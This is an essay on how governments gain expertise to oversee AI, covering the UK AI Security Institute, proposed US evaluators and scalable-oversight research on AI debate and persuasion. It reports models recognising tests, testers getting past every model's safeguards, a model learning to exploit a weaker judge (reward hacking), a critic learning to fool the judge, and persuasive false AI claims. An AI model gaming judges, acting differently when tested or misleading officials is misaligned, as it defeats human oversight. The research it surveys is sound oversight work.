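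The main worry is who funds the fellows. In 2023, Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. The funder may influence which problems fellows consider urgent, as the fairness activism in Pakistan changed how much officials spent on AI. The funding doesn't prove that a fellow's advice is biased, though, and many fellows presumably want stricter rules for AI companies.

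Without fellows, however, congressional offices would rely more on lobbyists. Transformer reports that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. Not all of this lobbying concerned AI. Kosar considers the fellowships broadly positive but asks why Congress depends on private money for expertise it could hire itself.

### The UK AI Security Institute

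Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the next government renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. To attract them, the government exempted the institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but much less than a leading AI company can pay.

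The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That annual spending, for work on a single technology, is nearly twice OTA's last budget in today's money. The government announced another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), described how quickly they had improved. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time in 2025, up from roughly a tenth of the time in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete some hacking tasks that normally require an expert with ten years' experience.

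It found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested and could get each model to answer requests it was supposed to refuse. But some safeguards had become much stronger. Experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute published a study of protein AI models that anyone can download. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data worked well as a safeguard, but the protection might not survive further training. A government that approved such a model could not assume it would stay safe after other people modified it.

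All such results are weaker evidence when a model can recognise the test.

### How findings reach ministers and companies

The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that, for its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Because the institute is part of a ministry, it can tell a minister about a worrying result without waiting to publish a report. But outsiders often can't tell what the minister heard or whether it changed anything.

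The institute's influence on companies is easier to see. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Companies have good reason to welcome such reports before a release, when they can fix a weakness before the public discovers it, but less reason to welcome a finding that they should not release the model at all. The institute has no power to block a release.

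### When a company or a foreign government says no

The institute also has no legal right to examine a model, though companies usually give it access voluntarily before release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting the institute test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

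Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official who justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and added that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. By 11 October the US government had reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

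The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that Britain's institute, despite its skilled staff and more funding than any similar body, could not test a model when the company or its home government refused. A law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would give the institute more leverage. A company could respond by not selling there, so the law would work best if other large markets had similar rules.

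### Independence, speed, access and influence

| | Office of Technology Assessment | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Twelve legislators, half from each party | A government ministry |
| Usual time to an answer | About 18 months | Sometimes before a model's release |
| Main evidence | Other people's research and the views of outside experts | Its own tests, on models that companies agree to share |
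| Who receives the findings | The committee that asked, and usually the public | Ministers and AI companies, with some results made public |
| Power to stop a product | None | None |

OTA was more independent than the institute of the companies whose products it studied. It didn't need their permission to write about a technology, and it could publish conclusions they disliked. But it depended on legislators for funding, and a new majority closed it within a year. The institute has survived a change of governing party, perhaps because ministers of both parties found it useful. But a body inside a ministry would have more difficulty publishing a finding that embarrassed its minister.

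An 18-month study would not help much in deciding whether to allow a particular AI model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 within three weeks of each other. The institute can test models at closer to that pace, but its tests address a narrower question. In the example of AI agents that approve loans, it could test whether an applicant can trick an agent into approving one. It could not tell a legislature how many wrongful refusals to accept in return for cheaper credit, or who should compensate a borrower. OTA's method is better suited to those questions, which do not become outdated with each new model.

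The institute's tests also mainly cover security, so a finance ministry would need different specialists to check a machine-designed tax schedule. The British government is funding some work closer to economics. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, lists another £23 million for an AI Economics Institute in the October 2026 budget.

Bank regulators expect the people who review a bank's models to have enough standing to get a model changed, as part of what they call effective challenge. Neither body had that standing. Legislators could ignore an OTA report, and a company can release a model despite the institute's concerns. This may have made both bodies easier to work with, since people share information more readily with an adviser than with someone who can punish them. But an adviser's warning has an effect only if someone with more power acts on it.

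### Government evaluators inside AI companies

Some members of Congress want evaluators with more power. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs defended it by saying, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A fuller draft followed in early December.

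*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal to place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Internal use matters because a company may rely on a model for its own research long before the public sees it. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government still wouldn't have the supervisor Brunnermeier envisions, with a more capable model than the firms have, but its evaluators could at least examine a firm's strongest model before its release.

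In September, senators had discussed a related idea that would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products (Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organizations.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would also use private evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that they would register with the Commerce Department and that AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition may not keep the evaluators impartial. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. The fee did not formally depend on the rating, but a bank could take its next deal to a more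 generous agency. An AI company might choose its next evaluator the same way.

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Where the evaluators would come from

The US has a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. Congress gives it $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million and letting the centre pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale. Their draft would also have given the centre a formal basis in law, which it lacked (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). They later split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the House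 floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Suppose the government placed ten evaluators in each of six companies and spent $400,000 a person on pay, equipment and support. The total would be $24 million, more than the centre's present budget but less than a quarter of the proposed one. Congress could easily afford this, but finding 60 people who could do the job would be harder.

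Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70 per cent of new PhD graduates in AI go straight into the private sector. Leaving evaluation to independent organizations would not solve this problem, because they would compete for the same people.

Britain's experience suggests that a government can attract some of these people with interesting work, early access to models and flexible pay. It could also borrow academics for a year or two, or train its own evaluators. Training would take time, and the same programmes often supply both government and AI companies. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK institute among the employers that alumni of its programmes joined that year.

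### Do in-house experts come to depend on the firms?

An evaluator who used to work for an AI company, needs its cooperation every day and may want a job there later has several reasons to be lenient with it. This could lead to regulatory capture even if she is honest. Hatheway adds that researchers outside the companies often rely on them for computing power, which influences the questions they ask. The British government is also accepting help from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models for a new biosecurity initiative, which is separate from the institute but part of the same package of security spending.

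Banking gives reason to worry that officials will defer to the companies they oversee. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Some of them worked full time inside the banks they supervised. In his 2009 report, Beim described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee told him that it took only three weeks to see supervisors being won over by their bank.

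Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in a 2014 study of US bank regulators' careers, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks valued people who understood demanding rules, in which case regulators could improve their job prospects by being tough and competent. Neither study covered AI, where a handful of companies employ most of the specialists, so an evaluator who offended one company would have few other potential employers.

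The best reply to the objection is that governments without experts depend on the companies even more. An official who can't test a model has to accept the company's description of it, which is the position Senator Bartlett complained about in 1963. The institute also reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, which shows that former company staff can produce unwelcome findings. This evidence is not conclusive, because the institute chooses which findings to publish.

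Rules can reduce the danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant but moves them to another site after at most seven years. Federal law also makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have recently examined. For AI evaluators, a government could create a legal right of access, so that a company could not punish a critical report by withholding its next model. The government could also pay for its own computing power and publish a summary of each test, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

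These rules would make recruitment harder, because someone who has to wait a year before joining an AI company will want more pay in the meantime. Moving evaluators between companies would also make them learn new systems just as they are becoming useful. With 60 evaluators, a government could perhaps keep two people at each company for longer and rotate the rest. Otherwise, after every move, only the company's own staff would remember how the previous model had behaved.

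## AI systems as advisers to people who know less

A government that cannot hire enough evaluators could give its officials AI advisers. Within minutes, a chatbot can summarize a company's safety report, explain a tax schedule that another program designed, or look for mistakes in a bank's credit model. But the official would be using one system she cannot understand to check another. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. One method they have tested on people is debate.

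### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, usually over a few rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI system. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In most of these experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

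The hope is that lying is harder than telling the truth when an equally able opponent is looking for the lie. Suppose one program claims that a bank's borrowers have stopped repaying loans worth $400 million, and its opponent claims $600 million. The bank has 10,000 loans, too many for an official to check. But she can ask both programs to divide their totals between the first 5,000 loans and the rest. They must disagree about at least one half, so she picks a half they disagree about and asks them to divide it again. After at most 14 divisions, they disagree about a single loan, and she can look up its payment record. If one program has told the truth throughout, the record will prove the other wrong.

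Theorists have proved that a judge with limited abilities can settle very complex questions through debates of this general kind. But policy questions seldom divide neatly into steps that a judge can check. Deciding whether lending programs will make credit less stable requires judgement at every step, and a dishonest debater could offer an argument so tangled that nobody finds the flaw.

### The experiments of 2024

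*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judges had not. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Each debater made three arguments of up to 150 words, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

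| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the AI systems more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win the judge's approval. In debates before AI judges, this made the judges more accurate, because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate.

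These debates partly tested whether the judge could obtain information that only the debaters had. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks. However, it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, and even then the judge did better still by reading the article. An official with a readable source should probably start by reading it.

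A single adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is also a weak comparison. Kenton and colleagues therefore separately examined cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 84 per cent of the questions without an article. The judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent challenged its choice, the judges were slightly less accurate if the choice was right but much more accurate if it was wrong.

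### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments recruited people who already had opinions on the topic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate between AI advisers raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while accuracy with a single AI adviser went from 61 to 60 per cent.

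Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on obscure scientific and technological topics. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent among people who read a debate and fell from 51 to 49 per cent among those with a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so luck may account for part of its gain, and 58 per cent is not far above guessing. On related questions, the rise from 51 to 58 per cent was not statistically significant, although Carro and colleagues wrote that the benefit carried over. Accuracy rose more, from 46 to 65 per cent, when the researchers combined several judges' votes with different weights.

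When the judge was a weaker AI system, debate improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be chance. An agency that used a cheap model to judge debates between expensive ones could therefore get worse answers than the cheap model would give alone.

Some of this variation may depend on what the judge does with an objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems and another criticize its answer. This helped the judge in three of five combinations of models, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended only to summarize its objections.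 One round of criticism gave most of the benefit, so an agency might not need a full debate. But five combinations are too few to show that these results hold generally.

Rhetoric can also mislead judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a suggestive early framing. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training that rewards a model for winning would similarly select for such tricks.

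There is some evidence that an opposing critic limits this problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when there was no critic. Adding one kept the judge reliable for many more rounds of training, although the researchers had to restrain the critic to stop it from learning to fool the judge too.

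### When the adviser is more persuasive than any person

Most officials who ask a chatbot for advice will hear only one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive that side can be. Members of the public had a text conversation about a British policy, typically lasting 14 minutes, with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI systems.

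The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and how much people thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much was false.

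Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in charitable donations as professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading is reassuring about public opinion but less so about officials, because an official may approve a trading program on the day of the conversation, and her approval stands even if she later changes her mind.

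The participants were answering a survey, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them. An official has more time and can consult colleagues and files. But she is most likely to ask for advice when she is unsure, which is also when people are easiest to mislead. In experiments described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own answer. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth.

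The experiment on COVID-19 claims shows what this can cost. Rahman and colleagues reported how often people were right after hearing a single adviser:

| Person's first answer | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% right afterwards | 49% right afterwards |
| Wrong | 75% right afterwards | 19% right afterwards |

Suppose an official who would be right 60 per cent of the time alone responded to advice in the same way. With an adviser that was right 90 per cent of the time, she would be right 79 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who consulted an unreliable chatbot also did better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot did alone. With an adviser that always argued for the wrong answer,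 the official would be right only 37 per cent of the time.

Her resistance makes her less accurate in the first case, since she would have been right 90 per cent of the time if she had accepted everything. In the second case, it is her only protection. If the adviser persuaded her every time, she would be exactly as accurate as the adviser and would no longer be checking anything. She would also have no way to tell a good adviser from a bad one, because both would convince her.

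### Testing an adviser's explanation

An official might try to protect herself by asking the adviser to explain its reasoning, but she would have to test the explanation too. Economists would normally look for a way to give people an incentive to be honest, as when an insurer offers a cheaper policy with a large excess that only careful drivers will want. Brunnermeier argues that no comparable incentive makes an AI agent's account of itself truthful, so the account is what economists call cheap talk.

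He suggests varying the inputs, testing the system's behaviour or examining its internal workings. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a higher capital requirement and gives rising house prices as the reason. An analyst could run the system again with the same data but flat house prices. If it still recommended the increase, the recommendation probably did not depend on house prices. If it changed its recommendation, the explanation would have passed one test, though other factors might matter just as much. The analyst would need access to the system and control over its data, which a minister with an ordinary chatbot subscription does not have.

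An explanation can be useful even if it does not describe how the system reached its answer. If the explanation is that a higher requirement will reduce lending because banks keep a margin above the minimum, an economist can investigate whether banks do that and judge the argument on its merits, even if the system did not use it.

### Governments that have used AI for policy work

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a formal advisory role. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026 (The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025)). The system also advises the boards of federal bodies and government companies (Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*). In January 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general said that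 responsibility and authority must remain "firmly human" (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)). To judge whether the system improves decisions, outsiders would need to see what it recommended, what ministers did and how things turned out.

The results are clearer in South Africa, where the communications department published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. News24 reporters checked its academic references and found that some did not exist. At least six of the 67 were invented, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, and editors of the journals confirmed that they had never published the articles (ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*). The minister, Solly Malatsi, thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He announced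 in April that the draft would be withdrawn, and formally withdrew it in June. The department suspended two officials while it investigated, and planned to publish a new draft in January 2027 (ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026)).

A similar problem reached a US court in August 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services had rewritten the conditions for its teenage pregnancy prevention grants. Of seven articles cited in the grant documents, two appeared to be invented and three were missing from the journals named, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). Judge Christopher Cooper inferred that AI was involved, calling this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but the department had not admitted it. He blocked the new conditions while the case continues, partly because the department had not explained its policy. The 53 grants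 the department had already cancelled stayed cancelled for the time being (South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026)).

In both cases, anyone with a library catalogue could have found the mistakes without knowing anything about AI or public health, but the departments evidently didn't routinely require anyone to check. A mistaken judgement about how banks or taxpayers will respond to a new rule would be much harder to find, because there is no reference to check it against. These cases may also make AI advice look worse than it is, since reporters are unlikely to notice a memo that an AI system improved.

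### Four safeguards compared

Suppose an AI adviser recommends that the invented country's central bank raise its capital requirement from 10 to 12.5 per cent and forecasts that lending will fall to $387 billion. The central bank could protect itself in several ways.

**Claims that people can check.** The bank could accept only advice that rests on sources, data and calculations its staff can verify. Checking these is quick and cheap, and would probably have caught the invented references in South Africa. But an adviser can mislead with true statements by leaving out other facts. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes people made with a single adviser in earlier experiments arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The rule would also exclude some of the most useful advice, because staff cannot verify predictions of how bankers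 will react to a requirement they have never faced. Limiting the length of the advice would make it easier to check, and the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that it would also make the adviser less persuasive.

**Advisers from rival suppliers.** The bank could ask another company's model for the best case against the increase, which might bring out what the first adviser omitted. How much this helps depends on how many mistakes the two share. Suppose each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about ten questions and disagree on about 180, which staff can then check. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong on 50 questions, and their agreement will make those errors look more trustworthy. Models that learned from similar text probably share many errors. Rival AI companies may also have a common interest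 in how some questions are answered, such as how strictly to regulate AI.

The best way to use two advisers may depend on who is judging. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreements step by step instead of debating to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average, but stronger judges did about 3 per cent worse. An official new to banking might therefore learn more from two advisers who try to agree than from a debate, while the opposite might be true for an experienced supervisor.

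**Experts who audit a sample.** Economists at the bank could work through some questions themselves and compare their answers with the adviser's. Ganum and Atashbar (2026) made such a comparison at the International Monetary Fund in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* Advanced GPT models matched the economists on 76 to 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions and were 71 to 75 per cent accurate on ratings. The models also tended to give higher and less varied ratings than the economists did. An official who read one answer at a time could easily miss this optimism and overlook a weak bank as a result.

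An audit can miss rare mistakes. If five of the adviser's 1,000 answers in a year are dangerously wrong and experts check 50 at random, there is a 77 per cent chance that they will miss all five. The bank should therefore check every answer behind a major decision and sample the rest. Audits also depend on experts who can do the work without the adviser, and those experts may become scarce if AI takes over the tasks that train beginners. When the adviser knows more than the experts, a disagreement between them may mean that the experts are wrong.

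The bank can check the adviser's forecast of $387 billion by writing it down and later comparing it with what happens. A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. An adviser that gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Eloquence does not improve the score, and the bank can calculate it without knowing how the adviser makes its forecasts.

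The main drawback is that scores come slowly, and a developer may replace the model before there are enough of them. The bank can also score forecasts only for the policy it adopts. If it raises the requirement, it will never learn whether the forecast for leaving it unchanged was right. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to score. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a banking crisis at 1 per cent a year when it is really 6 per cent. There is about an even chance of 11 years without a crisis, and throughout that time the adviser would score better than a rival that gave the correct figure.
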